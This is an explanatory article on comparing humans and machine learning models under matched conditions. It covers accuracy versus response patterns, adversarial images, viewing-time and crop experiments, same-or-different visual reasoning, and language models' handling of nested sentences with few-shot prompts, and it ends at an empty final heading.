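# Comparing Humans and Machine Learning Models Under Matched Conditions: Response Patterns Versus Accuracy

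## Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

In a human–model comparison, researchers give the same kind of test to people and to a machine learning model, a program that has learned its task from data, and compare their answers. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists do this to find out whether a model sees, reads or reasons as people do. The model may be an image classifier, which assigns a photograph a label such as "cat", or a language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer almost any question put into words. The text a researcher gives a language model before it answers is the prompt.

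An item is one test question or stimulus, such as a photograph or a sentence. A trial is one response by one person or model to one item, and accuracy is the share of trials answered correctly. Many tests use forced choice, meaning that everyone must pick from a fixed set of answers, which makes scoring easy.

Researchers use scores to study abilities they cannot measure directly. *AI Model Evaluation*, an encyclopedia entry (Hu, 2026), gives the example of mathematical ability. To study it, a researcher picks a task, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, writes 1,000 problems and summarizes the answers with a metric. One metric is accuracy, and another is mean error, the average distance between the model's answer and the correct product. Two models could have the same accuracy because each gets 900 products right, but if one misses the rest by 1 and the other by tens of thousands, few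 people would say they multiply in the same way.

Accuracy leaves out the response pattern, which is how responses vary across items and conditions. It includes which items a person or model misses, which wrong answers they give, how their answers are distributed and how long they take.

### Eight items, six right

Suppose a person and two image classifiers label the same eight photographs, choosing each time between cat, dog, car and boat.

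| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | 6/8 |
| Model A | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | 6/8 |
| Model B | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | 6/8 |

The two models have the same score in the last column, but the rest of the table shows that they behave differently. Model A makes mistakes on the same photographs as the person, while model B gets the two photographs the person found hard right.

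There are 28 ways to miss two photographs out of eight, and all of them give a score of six. If a model's two misses fell at random, they would match the person's exact pair 1 time in 28, share one photograph with it 12 times in 28, and share none 15 times in 28. Model B's result is therefore what one would expect if its mistakes were unrelated to the person's. Model A's match is suggestive, but a real comparison needs far more than eight photographs, and a correction for the agreement that two good scores produce by chance. The table also shows only whether each answer was right or wrong. On photograph 3, the person may have mistaken a cat for a dog while model A mistook it for a car.

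Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) report in *Beyond accuracy* that people and the standard image classifiers of the time both scored about 96% on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Scores that high leave about four errors per hundred trials to compare, so the study also used harder pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings.

Even when people and models both answer correctly, they may be using different rules. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a test with puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Mitchell's group asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well. When people produced the right grid, they also stated the intended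 rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models' grids still counted as correct in the accuracy score, although the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples only by accident, for instance by relying on the code numbers that stood for the colours.

### When the test makes the difference

A gap between scores is no easier to interpret. Suppose model B labels the eight photographs again, choosing from a thousand labels while the person still chooses from four. Random guessing gets two of eight right on average with four labels, and nearly always none with a thousand. If model B now scores lower than the person, part of the gap comes from its longer list of labels.

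Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Listeners who lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses have run out of working memory, but they still know the grammar. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge. To tell these kinds of failure apart, psychologists look for an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides the ability in question, and check whether the failure persists when they remove it.

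Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about where the toys will go. This may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that unsupported objects fall, so experimenters used a test that did not require infants to use their hands. They showed infants small puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and timed how long the infants looked. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

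Firestone concludes that infants knew about gravity all along, which slightly overstates what they know. Baillargeon (2001), reviewing experiments with boxes and platforms, describes knowledge that develops in stages. At three months infants expect a box to stay up if it touches the platform anywhere, even on the side. At around five months they expect it to stay up only if it sits on top. At six and a half months they expect it to stay up only if more than half of its bottom rests on the platform, and only at about a year do they allow for a lopsided box. The fairer test removed the crude difference between infants and adults but revealed a finer one that nobody could have found by watching toys fall.

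The psychologist Jean Piaget held that infants younger than about nine months do not understand that hidden objects still exist, because they do not search for a toy under a cloth. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five month old infants*, put a box behind a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge. Five-month-olds looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped against it, which suggests they knew the box was still there. But when Hood and colleagues, in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, turned similar looking-time experiments into search tasks, two-year-olds failed to show an understanding that four-month-olds had apparently shown by looking. Searching may demand an ability that two-year-olds still lack, or a long look may take less knowledge than a search does. We cannot tell which from the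 scores alone, and a researcher whose model passes the easy version of a test and fails the hard one has the same problem.

Firestone's other case had the opposite result. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract for English, so speech is an unfair test of their capacity for language. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) tested a chimpanzee in American Sign Language instead. People raised the chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a home from the age of two weeks and signed to him and to one another. Nim learned 125 signs and produced more than 19,000 combinations of them. Some had a regular order. "More" tended to come first, and "me" tended to follow a verb.

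By those counts Nim looked a good deal like a small child, but differed on other measures. Children's utterances grow longer as they learn to talk. Nim's average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs during the last 19 months of the project, even as Nim's vocabulary rose from 42 signs to 125. The team then transcribed three and a half hours of videotape and found patterns that none of the teachers had noticed. Nim mostly signed right after a teacher or while the teacher was still signing. In about a third of the transcribed utterances, Nim only repeated signs the teacher had just made, compared with 18% for children at a comparable stage. Nim added something new to the teacher's signs in 7% of utterances, compared with 21% for the children.

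Here a fairer test confirmed the difference, though one can question how fair it was. Nim had sixty volunteer teachers over the project, many of them not fluent in sign language, and the turnover upset him more and more. A human child might also have learned poorly under those conditions. In favour of the conclusion, Terrace and colleagues found the same dependence on the teacher's last signs in films of other signing apes, and this was not the result the project had aimed for. According to Cantor (2019), in *Project Nim Revisited*, Terrace chose the name Nim Chimpsky as a poke at Chomsky, whose theories he challenged.

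Firestone argues that researchers should compare machines with people by the same standards they use for infants and chimpanzees. Before concluding that people and machines differ fundamentally, they should rule out superficial explanations by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or suiting the task to each.

### Animal minds and single trials

Comparative psychologists, who study cognition in other animals, learned this caution partly from embarrassing successes. Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry judged the horse's abilities genuine because Hans succeeded even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not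 see the questioner's face. Hans's overall accuracy had suggested that he could do arithmetic, but his pattern of responses across conditions showed that he was reading faces to know when to stop tapping.

In infant research, too, the same choice can have more than one explanation. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a different puppet push it down, and they nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the pusher. The 2007 study's first author disputed that result, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

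The procedures in such work have to be equivalent, but they need not be identical. Firestone points out that studies of how different species learn from reward give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because money is useless to a rat. Hu reports that researchers disagree about whether to make similar adjustments for machines. Some want people and models to take exactly the same test, while others want each test to fit the system that takes it.

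The interest in individual errors comes instead from psychophysics, the laboratory study of how physical stimuli give rise to perception. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a typical experiment, in which someone sits in a dark room, looks at simple lines or dots on a screen and responds when a particular one appears. In the 1960s the psychologist David Green argued that psychophysics should try to predict a person's response on each trial. He called this "molecular" psychophysics, in contrast to "molar" psychophysics, which pools the trials into a percentage. Green also expected that accuracy would stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models became advanced enough.

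His programme makes sense only if people's responses depend on the particular item. If errors were random lapses, a model could not predict which items people would get wrong. Isabelle and Colburn (1995), in *Binaural detection with reproducible narrow-band maskers*, had five listeners try to detect a faint tone in noise, using a fixed set of 30 noise samples. Each listener was consistent from one part of the experiment to another, and the responses depended strongly on which sample was playing. Berg (1992), in *A profile analysis model*, used trial-by-trial analysis to estimate how much weight a listener gives to each frequency in a complex sound and how much random variation the listener's own hearing adds, neither of which can be read from the percentage of correct answers.

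Geirhos and colleagues applied Green's idea to comparing people with image classifiers, which requires both to respond to exactly the same stimuli. They also recommend shuffling the order of the stimuli for each person. People make more errors late in a session as they tire, and with a fixed order those errors would fall on the same items for everyone.

### What the comparison is for

Whether model A in the eight-photograph example is better than model B depends on what someone wants from a model. If the purpose is to measure what a model can do, the two are tied. People's scores then serve at most as a benchmark, and it doesn't matter whether a model reaches its right answers the way people do. A good test for this purpose removes auxiliary demands, although Hu notes that researchers may want to see a model at its best under ideal conditions or to find the point where it fails, and these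 goals need different designs. Errors are still worth examining for clues to how the model works and where it will fail next.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguish between tools and models in science. A neural network that tracks an animal's posture in video is a tool, and it does not matter whether it processes images as we do. A network proposed as an account of human object recognition has to predict what people do, including their mistakes. Model B is therefore a poor theory of the person in the table. A third model that gets all eight photographs right is also a poor theory, or at least a worse one than model A. Wichmann and Geirhos hold that predicting responses to single images is a much stricter requirement than matching overall accuracy. They also want a theory to have parts whose workings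 help a scientist understand the behaviour, and a network can predict responses very well while being nearly useless for this purpose.

A researcher may also want to use the model in place of human participants. Firestone describes the prospect of a "virtual psychophysics", in which machines respond to sets of stimuli too large for any group of volunteers, but places a purely virtual neuroscience well in the future, if it comes at all. A model used this way need not explain anything, but it must match people on items that no person has yet answered, since only those items require a substitute. It must also reproduce people's disagreements. If 60 people in 100 call a blurred animal a dog and 40 call it a cat, a model that always answers "dog" agrees with the majority but does not reproduce the 60–40 split.

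## Matching what each side perceives and which answers it may give

Given the same image file, a network receives every number in it, but a person sees only what the screen can display and the eye, which is sharp only near the centre of gaze, can resolve. A classifier must also pick its answer from a fixed list, while a person can say anything. Firestone discusses three remedies: imposing human limits on the machine, imposing machine limits on people, and giving each a task that suits it. For each remedy, Firestone describes an experiment in which an apparent difference between people and networks shrank, though some of these experiments are more convincing than others.

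### A retina for the network

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a network mislabel it. In a well-known example, a network labels a panda a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary image file to store, while people still see a panda. Some researchers took such cases as evidence that networks process images very differently from people. Firestone replies that if a change is too small for a screen to show or the eye to detect, people's failure to react to it is not evidence of how the mind processes images.

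Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations to fool ten convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier that scans a picture with small filters. They put a "retinal layer" in front of the networks, so the perturbations had to work after processing similar to the human eye's. The layer blurred each picture more strongly towards its edges, by an amount based on measurements of macaque vision and on how far people would sit from the screen. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which is enough to notice, although people with unlimited time generally still name the original object.

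Thirty-eight people then sorted pictures into two classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask (a rapid series of random patterns that interrupts processing of the picture).

Perturbations might cause errors simply by degrading the picture, so the team also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down, which keeps their overall statistics but breaks their alignment with the picture. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on pictures with the flipped perturbation. In another control, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups of pictures, they chose the targeted label more than half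 the time. This is better evidence, because degrading a picture would not by itself favour one wrong answer over the other.

The perturbations affected people much less than they affected networks. They fooled two networks between 57% and 89% of the time, although neither network had been used to compute them. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) put the drop in human accuracy at less than 10% in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

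It is also unclear how much the retinal layer contributed. Elsayed and colleagues used large perturbations, ten networks at once and very brief viewing, and any of these could have helped. They show one cat picture that looks less like a dog when made without the retinal layer, but they did not test a group of people on such pictures. Brief viewing limits people rather than machines, so the experiment combines two of Firestone's remedies. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up by an overlapping team.

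### The network's labels for people

Other adversarial images look like nothing in particular. Their creators described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". One is a pattern of grey bars that the network AlexNet confidently labels "crossword puzzle". But AlexNet had to choose from a thousand labels that did not include "grey bars on a swirling background".

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people a similar restriction. In the first experiment, 200 people online saw 48 adversarial images. Each image appeared above two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images, and people had to guess which one AlexNet had given. They agreed with AlexNet 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Further experiments used harder choices and other kinds of adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated the average agreement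 for all the experiments from the original data.

| What people chose between | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random label | 74% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 10% | 2% |
| Eight pictures of coloured static, to match one label | 29% | 12.5% |
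| Nine digits, for an altered handwritten digit | 16% | 11% |
| Two labels, for a photograph with a small altered patch | 73% | 50% |
| Two labels, for an altered 3D object | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone had instead summarized most of these experiments by counting the people who agreed with the network more often than chance. In the two experiments with 48 labels, 88% and 90% of people did. But chance there is one match in 48, so anyone with two matches was counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have been counted by the same method. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on even half the images.

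Forced choice can produce agreement by itself. Suppose the image is a golden blob and the options are "bagel" and "pinwheel". A person can pick "bagel" from the colour alone, without seeing whatever else the network responded to. Zhou and Firestone anticipated this problem and also had people choose between the network's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". Agreement fell but stayed above chance.

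For ten of the images, Dujmović and colleagues made the wrong options harder still by choosing them from those of the network's thousand labels that fitted the same visible features. For example, the network classified an image containing a bright orange curve as a volcano, so people chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Across the ten images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Agreement was 49.8% in another group that saw the same images with randomly chosen wrong labels. The network had been more than 99% confident in its answers with all thousand labels available.

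Hand-picked labels are not neutral either, since the researchers chose them because they fitted the image. But these labels were also among the network's options, and it did not choose them, so a test without them makes the choice easier for people than it was for the network. The 48-label results are harder to dismiss, with agreement at about five times chance. That agreement came largely from a minority of the images, including a "chainlink fence" that does look like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at chance or below.

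On this evidence, people and AlexNet agree only on which label fits best for some of the images. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. A classifier cannot express the difference between looking like a dog and being one, and neither can people in a forced choice. The agreement also does not extend to every kind of adversarial image. When Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static-like images, people did no better than chance on any of them.

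### Different crops for each side

Firestone's remaining remedy is to give people and machines different stimuli. Ullman and colleagues (2016) tested how little of a photograph people need to recognize what it shows. They cropped each picture or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half of their participants failed to recognize the object. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, report that the share of people who recognized the object fell by 0.71 on average between the last recognizable crop and a slightly smaller one. For computer vision models on the same crops, the drop was only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

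The crops were selected by where people started to fail, so people's accuracy was certain to drop, and only the size of the drop was unknown. A network could start to fail at a different point in the sequence, but nobody had looked for that point.

Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network in place of the participants. They started from the whole picture, kept the crop on which the network did best at each step, and stopped when it gave the correct label a probability below 0.5 on every smaller crop. The probability fell by 0.99 on average between the last recognizable crop and the best of the smaller ones. They also found a large drop on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

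The 0.99 is a drop in one network's confidence, which for a picture of glasses went from 0.9999 to 0.0002, while the 0.71 is a drop in the share of people who succeeded. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that the network's threshold is sharper than people's. Even if each person had a perfectly sharp threshold, the average drop across people would be smaller than one if their thresholds fell at slightly different crops. The result does refute the claim that networks have no such threshold.

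Another difference remains, because people and networks reach their limits on different crops. Funke and colleagues cite a study by Srivastava and colleagues (2019) that used crops selected by a network. The network's performance dropped fairly sharply on these crops, while people's did not. The reasoning used against the networks would then imply that people lack something critical for recognition, which is absurd.

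Whether it is fair to change the stimuli therefore depends on the claim. Researchers testing whether recognition breaks down suddenly can give each side its own crops, provided that they find them in the same way. But if the claim is that people and networks rely on the same parts of a picture, both must see the same crops, because a difference in crops would itself be the finding.

Suiting the stimuli to the model can also hide a failure. In another experiment, Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, drawn in black among other lines, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. People reached 88% when they saw one picture of each kind for a tenth of a second and said which contained the closed outline. With white lines, people scored 91%, but the network fell almost to chance, even after the team readjusted the network's decision threshold for the new pictures.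 If the team had tested only black lines because they suited the network, they would have concluded that it could recognize closed shapes. A second network, which could use only small patches of the picture, got close to 90% on the original task. It seems to have relied on the loose ends of short lines, a clue that the researchers had not meant to provide.

### How long people may look

Elsayed and colleagues limited viewing time partly to make human vision more like a feedforward network, which processes a picture in a single pass from input to answer. The brain's first 80 milliseconds or so of processing also seem to run mostly in one direction, before later areas start sending signals back to earlier ones. A mask is thought to disrupt that feedback.

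*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the time limit matters. The team rendered 51 kinds of object, such as a canoe and a corkscrew, both upright and in odd rotations. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. After each picture they saw a mask, then chose between two names. Afterwards everyone saw the pictures again without a time limit and took two seconds on average. The team gave the same two-way choices to five image networks and to several vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input.

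| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

People recognise rotated objects far better than the image networks or about equally well, depending on how long they see each picture. No viewing time is the correct one, because a feedforward network takes the same number of steps however long the picture is shown. Ollikka and colleagues chose 40 and 150 milliseconds after trial runs because they expected these times to give scores between chance and perfect. They suggest that viewing time is one reason why an earlier comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, which showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, found networks closing the gap. The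 earlier study also mainly distorted textures and colours rather than changing the pose.

When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, they and the image networks had similar scores but made different mistakes. The team sorted the rotated pictures by whether another network, EfficientNet, recognized them. The five networks scored 80% on the pictures EfficientNet got right and 54% on those it got wrong, while people did about equally well on both. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but people mostly did not. With so little time, people had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks could use surface patterns to tell them apart.

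The design favoured people in one respect. The wrong name on offer was usually EfficientNet's own mistake or its next-best guess, so the choices tended to be ones that would confuse another network. Dujmović and colleagues had made choices hard for people in the same way. When Ollikka and colleagues checked the pictures that EfficientNet had recognized, people without a time limit were still nearly perfect, compared with 82% for the best image network. The choice of pictures is therefore less likely to explain people's advantage, but the wrong names still came from EfficientNet.

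The vision-language models also had an advantage over the time-limited people because they received the two names together with the picture, while people saw the names only after the picture had disappeared. Ollikka and colleagues could not explain Gemini's high score. Gemini might fit the names to the picture as people do, or its training data might have included more rotated objects, or even these particular objects, which were available online.

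### Same or different

Firestone also describes a gap that remained after he considered all three remedies. It comes from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems with simple line-drawn shapes. In each problem, the solver sees examples of two categories and works out the rule that separates them. In some problems, the rule depends on whether two shapes are the same or different. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on the test. The networks learned many of the spatial problems, such as whether one shape is inside another, but stayed at or near chance on the same-or-different problems. On one problem that people learn from about six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million examples.

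Blurred vision could not explain the difference in performance, because people did better than the networks despite having weaker eyesight. Both chose between the same two answers, and nobody had designed the shapes to suit people. Even ducklings can learn similar distinctions. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep, at least for these networks.

In the same year, Funke and colleagues trained a larger convolutional network to solve all 23 problems with more than 90% accuracy, showing that a feedforward network could learn the relation. The network had already learned to classify photographs before it trained on 28,000 examples of each problem. Firestone called this approach an inefficient brute-force solution.

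The remaining difference was the number of examples needed to learn, which is harder to match. When trained on only 1,000 examples, Funke and colleagues' network did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones. They argue that this proves little, because adults have spent a lifetime seeing and comparing things before they take the test. That is a fair objection to comparing six examples with a million. The example of ducklings weakens this objection somewhat because they have had little time to practise, although evolution may have given them a head start that the network lacked.

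Later work suggests that training and architecture matter more than any general limit of neural networks. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) found that some transformers, a newer type of network, could judge new kinds of shapes almost perfectly if first trained on other images. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), convolutional networks with ordinary training on ten versions of the task stayed at chance but, as the title indicates, could learn the relation through meta-learning, which trains a network across many tasks so that it learns new ones more easily. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that even a small network can apply the relation to new patterns if training changes its internal representations enough.

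Vision-language models can attempt the problems from a handful of examples, which makes the comparison with people more even. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between one and nine examples of each of the 23 problems. They generated new pictures so that none could have been in the models' training data. People did better than every model. On problems with six objects, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than chance. These scores combine all 23 problems, so they do not show how well the models judged same or different alone.

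The conditions were not fully matched either. People received feedback after each answer and continued until they had seven right in a row, while the models normally got a fixed set of examples and one question. Fu and colleagues also tried an interactive version with GPT-4, but this did not help.

The models may have trouble seeing the shapes rather than comparing them. Fu and colleagues cite work in which vision-language models solved visual analogies when given the objects separately, but not reliably when the objects were all in one picture. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found leading models much better at matching the shapes of familiar objects than at matching abstract shapes, which the reasoning test uses. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), models did better relative to people at recognizing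 objects from outlines than at comparing the lengths of lines. If the trouble is in seeing the shapes, then parsing the picture is an auxiliary demand, and a low score on the same-or-different task need not mean that the model lacks the concept.

Fu and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, so their results do not show whether vision-language models released in 2025 and 2026 still do worse than people at same-or-different judgments.

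## Matching instructions, practice and effort

People in experiments usually get instructions, some practice and a reason to try hard, while a language model may get only the first half of a sentence. In a dispute over whether language models can handle nested sentences, reducing this difference reversed the result.

### Nested sentences

In centre embedding, one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Readers have to keep the cat in mind while they find out what the dog did. Writers seldom use more than one level of embedding, and speakers almost never do.

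Researchers make such sentences harder by putting a third noun before the verb. In "The dancers that the boy near the teachers watches are tired", the inner verb, "watches", has to be singular because its subject is "boy", but the nouns on either side of "boy" are plural. This is the PSP (plural, singular, plural) condition. Of the eight conditions, from SSS to PPP, language models have the most trouble with PSP.

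The dispute goes back to an experiment that Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) describe in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They studied a recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. It used only a few of its 1,300 units to track over a distance whether a noun was singular or plural. They predicted that it could track one subject this way but not a second one nested inside. The network did fail on such sentences, and when the two subjects differed in number, it got the inner verb wrong more often than right.

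The team then tested 61 Italian psychology students, who took part for course credit. They read sentences one word at a time, at two words per second, and reported any mistakes. Each student saw 540 sentences over two sessions. Each session began with 40 training trials, and after every trial the students learned whether they had been right. Like the network, they made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. But they did better than chance on the hard sentences, although only marginally (p = 0.028), and the network did not.

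Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, gave similar English sentences to several transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2. The test was zero-shot, so the models saw no worked examples, and they got no instructions. The team compared the probabilities that each model gave to the singular and plural verb. The models were almost always right when the inner verb came right after its subject, but when three words such as "near the teachers" came in between, all the English models did worse than chance in the PSP condition. The team concluded that transformers process syntax in a brittle way compared with people.

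### The retest

Unlike the models, the students had practised. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, repeated the test with DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and with a 7-billion-parameter version. The models sometimes got a few-shot prompt, which contains examples. The shorter prompt had two correct sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", and the longer one had eight. Only one or two of the eight were long nested sentences, and none came from the PSP condition. No noun or verb in the prompts appeared in the test.

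The table shows the percentage of errors on the inner verb. Lampinen calculated the human figures from the original data, using only each student's first encounter with each kind of error after training.

| Condition | People, first encounter | Chinchilla, no examples | Chinchilla, two examples | Chinchilla, eight examples | 7B model, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 15 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
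| SSP | 33 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| SPS | 27 | 15 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| SPP | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| PSS | 62 | 41 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| PSP | 54 | 92 | 19 | 16 | 22 |
| PPS | 20 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| PPP | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without examples, Chinchilla did worse than chance in two conditions, SSP and PSP. With two examples, it made fewer errors in every condition than the students had averaged over the whole experiment. With eight, its error rate was under 10% in every condition except PSP, where it was 15.8% according to the article's results, although a caption gives under 10% for all conditions. The smaller model also did better than the students in every condition, with either two or eight examples.

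Lampinen then tested Chinchilla on harder sentences. Adding two more plural phrases next to "near the teachers" raised its PSP errors only to about 20%. Adding another level of nesting, as in "The parents whom the dancers that the boy near the teachers watches know are tired", raised them to 39%, which was still lower than the students' average on ordinary PSP sentences.

The first column of the table casts some doubt on the students' advantage over the original models. When students first saw a PSP sentence with a wrong inner verb, they missed the error 54% of the time, no better than chance. This figure comes from about one trial for each of the 55 students who finished, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 67%. Each student saw this kind of error five times in all, and the training trials had included no PSP sentences with errors. The students' mistakes seemed to decline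 with exposure, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). They may have learned during the test, or they may have been slightly above chance all along.

People and Chinchilla also struggled with different sentences. People missed 40% of the errors in SPP, where Chinchilla was almost perfect with or without examples. People had the most trouble when the first two nouns differed in number, and Chinchilla when the inner subject was singular. Some of this difference may come from testing in different languages, since the students read Italian. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that English models lean towards plural verbs and Italian recurrent networks towards singular ones, perhaps because English adds an ending to the singular verb.

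### Context or coaching?

Lampinen argues that the examples showed Chinchilla what kind of text to write rather than teaching it the answer. A narrow cognitive model, such as a small network that has only ever seen correct sentences from an invented grammar, has just one task and can take a test without preparation. A broadly trained model has also learned to continue jokes and hurried forum posts, including their mistakes. Lampinen suggests that testing such a model without context is like shouting a question at a stranger in the street. Lampinen also searched Chinchilla's training text for sentences with a similar word pattern and read 50 of them. Of the 43 that were actually nested, at least seven contained clear grammatical errors.

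Without any examples, Chinchilla was wrong 92% of the time in PSP and never wrong in SPP. A model guessing between the verbs would be wrong about half the time in each, so these results suggest that Chinchilla strongly favoured the plural. Its success in the easy conditions therefore may not show that it already knew what to do.

Lampinen shows how such a leaning could cause errors only in hard sentences. If it adds 2 points to the plural verb, and an easy sentence provides 3 points of evidence for the singular while a hard one provides 1, the model gets the easy sentence right by a point and the hard one wrong by a point. If a few carefully written examples then add 1.5 points for the singular in both cases, the model gets both right without having learned any new grammar.

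Two of Lampinen's other tests support this account. Eight examples with no nested sentences still brought Chinchilla's PSP errors well below the students' rate, although errors fell further as Lampinen replaced them with nested ones. Attributing the test sentence to Noam Chomsky, without giving any examples, reduced errors overall but left PSP performance worse than chance. Plain instructions to complete the sentences carefully made little difference.

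But the examples seem to have done more than encourage good grammar. When Lampinen shuffled the example sentences into new prompts, one prompt had too many sentences with a singular noun followed by a plural one, and errors rose in conditions with the opposite order. Eight examples also reduced Chinchilla's errors on the outer verb from 76% to 9% in SPP but raised them from 4% to 21% in PSP. A prompt that only encouraged good grammar should not have made the model worse at anything. The examples probably also weakened the model's bias towards plural verbs, which had been helping in PSP because the outer subject is plural. Lampinen ran most of these extra tests with only one prompt each, so the exact sizes of the effects may not replicate.

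Chinchilla could also have learned a shortcut that gives the right answer in all eight conditions, such as always matching the inner verb to the second noun. But in the sentences with an extra level of nesting, the second noun was plural when the inner verb had to be singular, so a model that followed this rule would have got all of them wrong. Chinchilla got 61% right.

Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, looked for shortcuts more systematically. They told models, for example, that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla, and the models had to work out which has a flat tail. Earlier models had failed at this without examples. The team gave 12 models up to six examples in which the correct animal always came first, or always came last, then tested them on items that fitted this pattern and items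 that broke it.

When the models had to judge which statement was more likely, such as "a wug has a flat tail" or "a dax has a flat tail", examples and instructions helped a great deal, and many models did almost as well as they did with real beavers and gorillas. When the models instead had to say which animal had a flat tail, several chose whichever position the examples favoured, and did worse than chance on items that broke the pattern. Models with extra training in following instructions were less prone to this, but one of them kept choosing the first animal even when the examples favoured the last.

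A few examples can bring out an ability or supply a shortcut, and a higher score alone does not distinguish between them. Researchers need test items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They should also limit their search for a better prompt, because otherwise they could excuse any failure by saying that nobody had found the right one. Lampinen mentions that critics make a similar complaint about claims of human competence, which no amount of poor performance can disprove. Lampinen suggests treating people and models alike, so experimenters who improved their instructions for people through pilot studies should put similar effort into the prompt.

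### What remained unmatched

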